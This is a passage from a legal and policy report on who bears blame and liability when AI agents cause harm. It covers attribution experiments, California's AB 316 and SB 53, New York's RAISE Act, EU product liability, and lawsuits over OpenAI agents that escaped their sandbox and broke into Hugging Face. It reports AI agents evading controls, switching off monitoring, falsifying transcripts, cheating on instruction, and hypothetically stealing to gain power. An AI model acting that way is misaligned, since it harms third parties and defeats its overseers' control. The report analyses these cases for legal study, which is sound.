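Participants saw Brown as the main cause when he ordered the hacking, even though the AI did all the work and acted last, but they saw the AI as the main cause when it chose to hack. The but-for test, which counts anything necessary for the harm as a cause, cannot explain this. When Brown asked the AI to make money and it chose to hack, his request and the AI's willingness to steal were both necessary for the theft, yet participants rated the two almost 30 points apart.

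The bottom two rows are nearly identical, and none of the differences between them is statistically significant. Participants judged an AI that robbed a bank to carry out Brown's request about the same as one that robbed it to gain influence for itself. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants looked for the party that acted knowingly and without outside constraint, which was the AI in both cases. If so, people's judgments depend on who chose the crime, regardless of who chose the goal behind it. The groups were small, though, so the study could have missed a real difference of about ten points.

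Brown's average rating of 49 for the power-seeking theft is surprising, since he only talked about his political plans. People disagreed widely, with individual ratings typically differing from the average by about 35 points. The story also described the conversation as triggering the AI's behaviour, which may have made Brown seem more involved than he was.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found a steady shift in perceived responsibility from the human to the AI. They gave 300 adults in China one of three stories about a legal decision that went wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated responsibility on a scale of 1 to 7.

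| What the AI did | Human reviewer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for and organised documents | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Made a recommendation that the reviewer could check and change | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Did most of the analysis, leaving the reviewer to look for obvious procedural errors | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The two results are compatible, because the AI in these stories never had a goal of its own. Each step gave the AI more of the work and the reviewer less chance to intervene. Liu and Li varied these features together, so they cannot tell which affected the ratings.

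### The same act by a person and by an AI

In the make-money theft, participants may have blamed the AI more than Brown because it was an AI or because it did the hacking. Carro and Lagnado separated these explanations in their third study by swapping the roles. An AI that wanted money for its own political campaign gave the instruction, and Brown broke into the bank. They compared 160 new participants' ratings with those from the second study.

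| Role in the theft | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank and did it | 94 | 74 |

The human received at least 20 points more in every role. So participants blamed the AI in the make-money theft because of what it did, and they would have blamed a person more for doing the same thing.

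The largest gap was for following orders. Carro and Lagnado think participants expected a person to be able to refuse but saw the AI as having little choice. That view of AI is less accurate for models whose developers train them to refuse crimes, such as the one attackers had to deceive in the 2025 espionage campaign.

The comparison is imperfect because it uses two separately recruited groups, and the second was about seven years older on average. Other experiments also give mixed results on whether people judge humans or machines more harshly. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a paper on how people blame owners and their property, notes that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

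### Adding a developer

The fourth study added a developer that had done something wrong. In the ordered theft, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the make-money theft, the developer had not done enough testing, and experts said proper tests could have revealed the problem. Brown was also at fault in this version, because he left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, even though the developer expected users to watch it.

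| Blame | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered theft, no developer in the story | 87 | 47 | – |
| Ordered theft, with developer | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Make-money theft, no developer in the story | 50 | 74 | – |
| Make-money theft, with developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer about equally whether it ignored its test results or failed to test. When the user told the AI to make money and it robbed a bank, they blamed the developer more than the AI. When the user, Brown, ordered the theft, they blamed Brown most but thought the developer was in the best position to foresee the harm (81 against 71 for Brown).

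Adding the developer significantly lowered Brown's blame in the make-money theft, even though the new story gave him a fault he didn't have before. The AI's blame also fell, by about five points, but this fall was not significant, and the two falls were not significantly different from each other. The study is therefore better evidence that a careless developer reduces the user's blame than that a careless developer leaves the AI's blame unchanged.

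The fall in Brown's rating also conflicts with Kiener's view that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. Participants could have given the developer points without taking any from Brown, but they rated him as if they were dividing a fixed amount.

Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when the AI had chosen the crime. This shows that people are willing to blame someone, but Matthias and Sparrow asked whether anyone deserves the blame. The developer was also at fault in both stories. A better test would include a careful developer in the story about the power-seeking theft, which none of the five studies did.

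The last study kept Brown's actions the same but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In the make-money theft, participants blamed the tool slightly more than the model (79 against 70). Brown's blame was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. Describing the AI in more detail seems to have reduced Brown's blame at least as much as adding a negligent company did.

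### Blame that cannot stay with the AI

A court cannot order an AI to pay compensation, so jurors who blame one have to shift that blame to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who receives it in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They taught 199 Americans a simple test of legal fault and gave each two stories about accidental harm, such as an AI deleting a business's data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that developed and deployed it.

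About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In a story about a leaked manuscript, three participants had first divided the fault identically, with 15% going to the AI, but they reassigned that 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
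|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company, and Participant B divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. Participant C reduced the company's share and raised the victim's and user's shares, which together grew by more than the AI's entire share.

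In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received a larger share of the blame once the AI was excluded. In 27%, one of them gained more than a proportional split would have given them. This matters to victims because their share of the fault can reduce their compensation. Some of the change may have come from answering a second time, since no comparison group answered twice with the AI still included.

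A clear story may also make people blame the AI more than they would in real life. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines mistakes whose source was unclear. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or another person, and the pair made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Across four studies, participants rated the employee's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher out of 100 when the partner was an AI. The effect appeared even when they imagined themselves as the employee. The researchers' analysis suggests that people saw the AI as less autonomous and so assumed the human was in charge.

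If the Zonda investigators never found out who chose to hack, Brown might therefore get more of the blame than he did in Carro and Lagnado's make-money story, where participants knew the AI had chosen to.

### Vague instructions from people who want to cheat

The make-money theft counts as misspecification because Brown presumably wanted to make money legally. But someone who wants a dishonest result may also give a vague instruction, because it lets them benefit from the cheating without asking for it.

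Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a standard measure of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six after rolling a two gained them four cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. In the first study, 597 people took part, and the share who were honest depended on how they instructed the program:

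- **No program.** About 95% of people who reported their own rolls were honest.
- **Explicit rules.** About 75% were honest when they had to state which number the program should report for each roll.
- **Training examples.** About 50% were honest when they chose the data that the program would learn from.
- **A broad goal.** Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

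A second study, in which people could choose whether to use the program, gave similar results. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how bad people feel about cheating. People who write "if the roll is two, report six" have to admit to themselves that they are lying, but they can avoid this by turning a dial towards profit and leaving the details to the machine.

The 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers defined honesty, since they counted every setting except full accuracy as at least partial cheating. The effect was also much weaker when people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as Brown did. The writers said that only about a quarter of these instructions asked for cheating, close to the result for explicit rules. People who read the instructions afterwards put the figure at 40%, so some writers may have hinted at cheating without admitting it. One participant, quoted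 in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

Brown could have meant his request in the same way. If he knew that the model tended to cheat when asked to make money, and hoped it would, the theft would be closer to misuse. His conversation would look the same if he were innocent, so an investigator may not be able to tell misuse from misspecification even with a complete record of instructions. The investigator would need evidence of what Brown knew and wanted. It would count against him if he had first asked for a robbery and been refused, or had seen the AI steal before and made the same request again.

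Someone like Brown would also have found the AI more obedient than a human accomplice. When Köbis and colleagues passed on instructions to cheat as much as possible, people followed about 25% to 40% of them across the die task and a similar task about taxes, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed about 60% to 95%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message greatly reduced the cheating. These models are now well out of date.

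People who use a machine may also be punished less. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. But this may not extend to someone who only takes an AI's advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that participants considered people who acted selfishly on an AI's advice more responsible than those who acted on a human's, but punished both groups equally when punishing cost money. People's stated judgments of responsibility therefore do not always predict how they punish.

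### What these judgements can show

Ordinary judgements matter to the law because courts rely partly on common sense to decide what caused a harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, quoted in *Causation Outside the Law*, wrote that causal judgements in law "appeal to a notion which is part of everyday life". In *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021), Knobe and Shapiro use experiments on ordinary people's judgements to interpret court decisions about causation. *Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence* objects that law is an artificial and highly technical system, so the understandings that count are not the general public's.

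Both sides could accept that the experiments help predict how a jury might react. They are much weaker evidence about who deserves blame. Brown did the same thing in both versions, but participants' blame for him fell by more than 20 points when the AI was described as two systems instead of one. If that is a mistake, it is not a good reason to excuse him, even if most people make it.

The wording of a story may also affect the answers. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put people in hospital. In one version the chatbot "made an error", and in the other the advice "was generated by" it. Students with little experience of AI held the chatbot more responsible in the first version. In a statistical model that allowed for experience,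 students also appeared to hold the company less responsible in that version, but this evidence is weaker because the company's average ratings were almost the same in both. Carro and Lagnado's make-money story strongly presented the AI as the one acting, with phrases such as "took the initiative", which may have raised the AI's ratings.

Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that their results may not hold outside the UK and the US, and that people may act differently from how they answer a questionnaire. They also suspect that participants assumed humans remain in control of even very capable AI. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that a company can switch off, but it could be false for a superintelligence. People might then blame a user or developer for failing to stop it when nobody could have.

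## Whether a system's independent act breaks the legal chain of causation

If Zonda National Bank sued the developer over the power-seeking theft, the developer might argue that the AI caused the loss by its own decision. California has barred that defence since January 2026. A developer there can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the theft, because courts usually decide whether a later act excuses an earlier wrongdoer by asking whether that act was foreseeable.

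### Two kinds of legal cause

In a negligence claim, the bank has to prove causation in two senses. *Cause in fact* means the developer's carelessness contributed to the loss. *Proximate cause* means the loss is closely enough connected to the carelessness for the developer to be liable.

Courts usually decide cause in fact with the but-for test. California courts ask whether the carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This test normally gives the same answer, but it also covers harms with more than one sufficient cause. If Brown's order and the AI's own aim would each have led to the robbery on its own, a California court could treat both as causes.

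Cause in fact has no natural stopping point. The teacher who taught the developer's founder to program is a but-for cause of the theft, but nobody would hold the teacher liable. Proximate cause limits liability, mainly to the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the bill that created the new rule, applies both tests to a hypothetical case. XYZ Corp. skips safety checks on its navigation software to save money. A self-driving car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping and injures a pedestrian. The crash would not have happened without the faulty software, and it was foreseeable because roads often close, so the pedestrian can win without anyone deciding whether the AI "chose" to accelerate.

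The word "proximate" can mislead people into looking for the nearest cause. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a boy drowned on a trip with another family, and the jury found that family negligent but not a proximate cause of his death. California's Supreme Court disapproved the jury instruction, partly because it could draw attention to whatever was closest to the death in time or space. In a case about an autonomous system, the AI will nearly always be closest to the harm.

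Foreseeability usually concerns the kind of harm, not the details of how it happens. A developer that could have expected its model to break into accounts for money is not excused just because the model used a security flaw that nobody knew about. This matters for superintelligence, which would probably use methods that no human had thought of.

The parties can describe the same harm more or less broadly. The bank would say that the developer should have expected its model to take money dishonestly, while the developer would say that no one could expect a chat about politics to end in a bank robbery. The choice of description can decide the case, and courts often leave that choice to a jury.

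### Later acts by people and by machines

A *superseding cause* is a later, independent event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. The traditional example is another person's crime. Hart and Honoré thought a free and deliberate act by someone exploiting the situation normally breaks the causal chain, because we treat such an act as a new beginning rather than a result of what came before.

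Courts now make a large exception when the risk of a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The crime then doesn't excuse the defendant. For example, a locksmith who fits a useless lock can't escape responsibility for a burglary by blaming the burglar.

The English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970) is a close parallel to an AI escaping from a test. Young offenders were on a supervised trip to an island. The owners of a yacht moored nearby said that the officers in charge went to bed, and that seven of the boys escaped by boat and damaged the yacht. The Home Office argued that it couldn't be liable for what the boys chose to do. The House of Lords disagreed, because boys escaping from an island were likely to take a boat. Lord Reid added that an intervening human act breaks the chain of causation unless the act was very likely.

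The law has no similar tradition of treating a machine's behaviour as the start of a new causal chain. An AI is not a legal person, so its unexpected act is more like a brake failing or a dog biting someone, and the court asks whether the defendant should have guarded against it. The developer's strongest argument for a superseding cause is therefore in the theft, where the AI followed a person's instructions.

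| | What came between the AI's release and the loss | What the developer could argue | What the bank could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered theft | Brown's crime | A criminal's free choice caused the loss | Criminals were bound to try this, and safeguards could have stopped them |
| Make-money theft | Brown's vague request and the AI's choice | Nobody expects robbery to follow from an ordinary request | Models had already cheated when told to make money |
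| Power-seeking theft | The AI's choice | Nobody could have expected the AI to have such an aim | Researchers had published warnings about power-seeking |

The bank has fairly good answers in all three cases, provided it can also show that the developer was careless, which may be harder than showing causation. A developer that had tested thoroughly and added every reasonable safeguard would not be negligent, however foreseeable the theft was. The bank would also have to show that the developer owed it a duty to prevent purely financial losses, and American courts are often reluctant to find one.

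Brown is liable for the theft he ordered. If the AI stole because he asked it to make money, his liability depends on whether an ordinary user should expect an AI to commit crimes in response to such a request. That is doubtful now, but may become less so as such incidents become well known. If the AI stole to gain power, Brown did nothing careless, so a claim against him would fail before the court considered causation.

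### What California's AB 316 bars

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's bill AB 316 became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant cannot use the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Two kinds of argument survive:

- "Any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability."
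- "Other evidence relevant to the comparative fault of any other person or entity."

The legislature's analysis describes the law as largely preemptive, because no court had tested the defence. Baker Botts, a law firm, writes that some AI developers have tried the defence. Both may be right, since a company can raise a defence that no court ever rules on. A tribunal in British Columbia had already rejected a version of it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

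The bar seems to prevent a defendant from arguing that the AI was a superseding cause. The Zonda developer could not tell a jury, "The AI decided to rob the bank, so we didn't cause the loss," but it could say, "We tested for this, found nothing, and no reasonable company would have expected it." Much of the evidence for the second argument would also support the first, so courts will have to decide how much a developer may say about the AI's independence.

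TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risk making companies liable even without fault (strict liability). The final text addresses most of this objection by expressly preserving arguments about foreseeability and other people's fault. The injured pedestrian would still have to show that XYZ's design or testing was flawed.

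The section's wording could cause disputes over who must prove causation. The defendant must normally prove an affirmative defence, whereas the plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove causation. The section lists evidence about causation and foreseeability under "any other affirmative defense", which gives plaintiffs some basis for arguing that the burden has moved to the defendant. But that would be an odd way to make such a large change, and the legislature's analysis still puts the burden on the plaintiff.

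The law also covers users. Brown "used" the AI in the make-money theft, so he could not defend himself by saying it acted autonomously. Even without that defence, he would be liable only if the bank proved that his request was careless.

A developer can still point to Brown's fault, but it probably can't assign a share to the AI, which is neither a person nor an entity in the usual legal sense. California divides losses such as pain and suffering by share of fault, but each defendant is generally liable for the whole of an economic loss. The bank could therefore usually recover all the stolen money from a negligent developer, which would have to pursue Brown for his share. The legislature wrote in its analysis that a victim's compensation falls in proportion to the fault of other parties, which is too simple for a bank theft.

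AB 316 probably changes the outcome of fewer cases than its wording suggests. The AI's independence was already a weak defense when a careless developer could have foreseen the harm, and the law still allows the stronger defense that no developer could have foreseen it. Its main effect may be to spare victims years of argument about whether an AI can be an independent cause.

### Laws that require reports

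New York's new AI safety law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no equivalent bar. It originally contained a clause about harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", separate from its provision on AI acting alone. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced the earlier text, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

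The amended Act no longer has that clause, but it still addresses the two situations in different provisions. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes an AI that, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. A later provision preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm.

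"Person" would cover a criminal user like Brown. "Factor" is broad enough that a developer might argue it includes the AI's own decision, an argument that California bars. The provision only preserves arguments the developer could already make, so it doesn't make this one a good defence. The Act gives victims no right to sue, but the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to report an incident or to follow the developer's own published safety plan.

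California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face intrusion. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, shows why. A developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

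| What a developer must report | How the Hugging Face intrusion compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known death or injury |
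| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The closest match, but the increase in catastrophic risk is open to dispute |

The fourth type excludes evaluations designed to bring out this kind of deception. That exclusion is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. Agents that secretly used a message board and falsified transcripts might satisfy the first part of the definition. The state would then have to show that their deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

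Because the thresholds are high, a developer would also probably not have to report any of the Zonda thefts, in which the losses were only millions of dollars. A developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days under SB 53 and within 72 hours under the RAISE Act. A report would inform the state about the harm, but neither law makes the developer compensate anyone for it.

### Liability without fault in the EU

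The AI's independence matters less under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, because a victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

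When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Matthias argued almost the reverse about the lift, that the machine's capacity to learn meant its manufacturer could not be responsible.

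A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, as long as a defect in the product also contributed to the harm. If someone exploits a security flaw in a home robot and makes it injure its owner, the owner can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover money from the criminal.

Proving a defect inside an AI could be very difficult. A court can therefore presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively hard and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that the defect was impossible to discover given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer might try this defence for a power-seeking AI, but published warnings about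 power-seeking would count against the developer.

The directive would still not help Zonda. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. A client whose savings disappeared would have suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover. Hugging Face could not claim either, because it is a company.

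A federal law could eventually remove some of the differences between American states' laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. New liability rules don't normally apply to earlier conduct, so the act is unlikely to decide the claims about Hugging Face, which concern events in July and before.

### The suits over Hugging Face

Two lawsuits in San Francisco now raise these questions about a real incident. Both are at an early stage, so their claims about OpenAI's conduct are allegations, except for facts that OpenAI has published.

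Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. Its main claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), is that OpenAI broke a California computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or by causing someone or something else to do so. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking on their own.

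AB 316 may not be enough, because it bars only one defence and the plaintiff must still prove knowledge under the computer crime law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges both that the agents knowingly broke in and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding finding out.

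Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, which is good evidence for the first allegation in one sense. But a court would have to decide whether an AI can "know" something under this law, and whether its knowledge counts as the company's, as an employee's often does. The second allegation avoids that problem but needs evidence of what staff knew. LASST alleges that OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. If so, staff knew that agents had got around their limits, but this does not show that they knew the agents would break into another company.

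LASST also has to show that it was harmed itself. It argues that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). But AB 316 concerns AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face rather than LASST, which chose how to spend its own time. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said that it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not.

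LASST is asking for court orders restricting OpenAI's conduct, not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports two main claims:

- **Unfair competition.** Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and deceived the public about its practices.
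- **Public nuisance.** This is an old legal category for conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, such as polluting a river. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's practices endanger the public, institutions and critical infrastructure.

These claims concern how OpenAI ran its business, so the state may not need to prove that anyone there knew about the attack on Hugging Face or wanted it, which would make its case easier than LASST's in this respect. The nuisance claim also requires the state to connect the company's practices to a danger to the public at large, which is hard because the best-documented victim is a single company.

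Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state's reasons, according to Smalley, are that OpenAI had warned about AI cyberattacks for almost ten years, removed protections from models during testing and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give full details.

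The warning signs are the strongest part of this argument if the state can prove them. A general warning about cyberattacks shows only that OpenAI knew of a broad danger, but agents' earlier escapes from their test environment made another escape much easier to foresee. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had been able to switch off monitoring. That disclosure came too late to show what OpenAI could foresee in July, and is more relevant to whether a court should order changes now.

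OpenAI has responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It says it takes misalignment seriously, has published detailed reports and has strengthened its safeguards since the incident. These are statements to the press, and its legal defence may differ. The point about other labs could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it weakens any argument that the harm was unforeseeable, because a lab can be expected to foresee a problem that every lab has identified. OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of circumstances, would better support that argument. The state could reply that only the route to the damage was unusual, and that agents told to hack had done the most obvious kind of damage.

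Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. They would be far higher if the court counted a violation for each person OpenAI allegedly misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order to change its practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

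### Criminal law without a criminal

When an AI acts on its own, the people behind it may lack the guilty state of mind that criminal punishment generally requires. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told KQED that the Hugging Face intrusion would probably violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a foreign state had carried it out deliberately. But the main hacking offences in that law require intentional access to a computer, and the people at OpenAI apparently didn't intend their agents to access Hugging Face's computers.

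The theft that Brown ordered is a simple case because criminal law already covers people who commit crimes through an *innocent agent*, such as an adult who sends a small child to steal. The child's lack of guilt doesn't excuse the adult, and the AI's wouldn't excuse Brown.

In the make-money theft, Brown didn't intend to steal, so he is not guilty of theft. A prosecutor might argue that he or the developer was reckless, meaning they knew of a serious risk and unjustifiably ignored it. But recklessness is usually enough only for certain crimes, especially those involving death or injury. Ignoring the test results would not make the developer guilty of theft, but the developer might face a manslaughter charge for ignoring them if the AI had killed someone.

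The power-seeking theft has the clearest purpose of the three, but the system that had this purpose cannot be a defendant. SB 53 and the RAISE Act get around this by testing whether the conduct would be a crime "if committed by a human". But taking money is theft only if the person intends to keep it from its owner, so the court has to imagine a human with the AI's apparent aims, and it still has to determine what those aims were.

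Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, propose a way to avoid asking whether an AI's independent act breaks the chain of causation. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that current AI systems don't have intentions as humans do. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by using an AI to do something that would be unlawful if an employee did it intentionally. They would therefore hold AI agents to objective standards, such as reasonable care, or treat them as intending the foreseeable results of their actions. In practice, this means requiring the people and companies behind the AI to reduce its risks.

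Under American defamation law, public figures who sue over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The rule keeps people from being frightened into silence, but an AI can't be frightened, so Ayres and Balkin would treat a defamatory AI more like a badly designed product. For copyright, they would ask whether a company had taken enough steps to prevent infringement, instead of examining the state of mind behind each output.

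The proposal works well for compensation because it would let a court deal with the make-money and power-seeking thefts in much the same way, by asking what the developer should have done to prevent them. It is harder to apply to punishment. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a criminal court could not tell jurors to presume that a person intends the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. A prosecutor could not simply attribute an intention to the AI and then to an engineer. Legislators could create a new crime of releasing a dangerously under-tested AI, but its guilty act would be the release, not the theft.

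Someone could also reject the premise that AI systems lack intentions. List thinks they can be agents with goals, and the experiments on changing a model's beliefs or circumstances give investigators some way to identify those goals. Ayres and Balkin limit their claim to existing systems, so better evidence of intention in future systems would not refute it. Such evidence might still weaken the case for ignoring intention, because a deliberate theft and an accidental transfer call for different repairs even if the same company pays for both.

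Their view of an AI as acting on behalf of people also fits the power-seeking theft badly. Employers often aren't liable for what an employee does purely for private ends. If courts applied that rule to AI, a developer would have its strongest defense when the AI was most out of control. AB 316 prevents this in California only if courts treat "it was acting for itself" as a claim that the AI acted autonomously, which seems the natural reading.

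### What a ruling could settle

The court in LASST's case could decide whether an organisation that the AI did not attack can rely on AB 316, and whose knowledge counts when an AI breaks into a computer. The court in the state's case could decide whether unsafe testing is an unfair business practice or a public nuisance. Either court might also have to decide how specifically a developer must foresee what its agents will do.

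Either case could end with these questions unanswered. The court might dismiss LASST's suit because the nonprofit did not suffer the kind of harm needed to sue, without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law. The state might win only on its claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which could be true whether or not those safeguards would have prevented an attack. If the parties settled, there might be no findings.

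Decisions by California's trial courts don't bind other courts, so even a clear ruling would set a precedent only after an appeal. That precedent would cover only California law, and a developer sued in New York could still argue that its AI's decision was a superseding cause.

A finding that the intrusion was foreseeable in July 2026 would also be about what OpenAI knew then. Other developers have since read the reports on how it happened, so they would find it much harder to claim that a similar attack surprised them. The finding would be less useful to a court considering an AI that had concealed an aim of its own, as in the power-seeking theft, because most of OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test.

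## Who should carry the duty to prevent the harm

California and LASST sued OpenAI only after its agents had broken into another company. The party most to blame for such harm may not be the best one to hold the duty to prevent it. Brown is most to blame for the theft he ordered, but a duty not to rob banks does little to stop people who, like him, have already decided to do so.

### The cheapest avoider

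The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. One way to do this is to make whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply pay for it, even if they were not at fault. This *cheapest cost avoider* then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. In a later article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi added that this party must be in a good position to compare those costs and act on the result.

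Suppose thefts by one AI model would cost 100 banks a total of $10 million a year. Each bank could protect itself for $80,000, a total of $8 million, or the developer could retrain the model for $1 million. Either would cost less than a year of thefts, but retraining is much cheaper because one company does it once.

The three Zonda thefts call for different precautions.

| | Ordered theft | Make-money theft | Power-seeking theft |
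|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to refuse crimes | Train it to stay within the law when pursuing a goal | Check its aims before release, or don't release it |
| Deployer | Vet users and watch for hacking | Tell the AI to act legally in every task | Limit what it can reach and watch for hacking |
| User | Don't order the theft | Ask for legal methods | Nothing useful |
| State | Punish people who order crimes | Set standards for testing | Require evidence of safety before training or release |

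Brown could prevent the theft by not ordering it, but he wants the money, so the law also needs to put a duty on someone without that motive. The developer and the deployer are the obvious candidates.

In the make-money theft, Brown could have added the word "legally" if he had known he needed to. Deployers could add it much more reliably, and with little effort, by putting it in the standing instructions that the AI reads before every task. The developer would also need to correct the training, because the model might still tend to cheat.

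The deployer can make the power-seeking theft harder, but only the developer can examine the model's training and weights for signs of a tendency to seek influence. If a reliable check exists, the developer can therefore prevent the theft with the least burden. If nobody knows how to check, the least burdensome precaution may be not to build the system.

The bank can also help in all three cases by repairing its security flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, deployers, users and companies that host models to secure the systems they control. Several layers of defence are sensible because any one can fail. But when everyone shares a duty, each party can easily leave it to someone else, and developers benefit if other companies carry part of it. We can use Calabresi's question to assign each precaution to one party.

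### Defences outside the model

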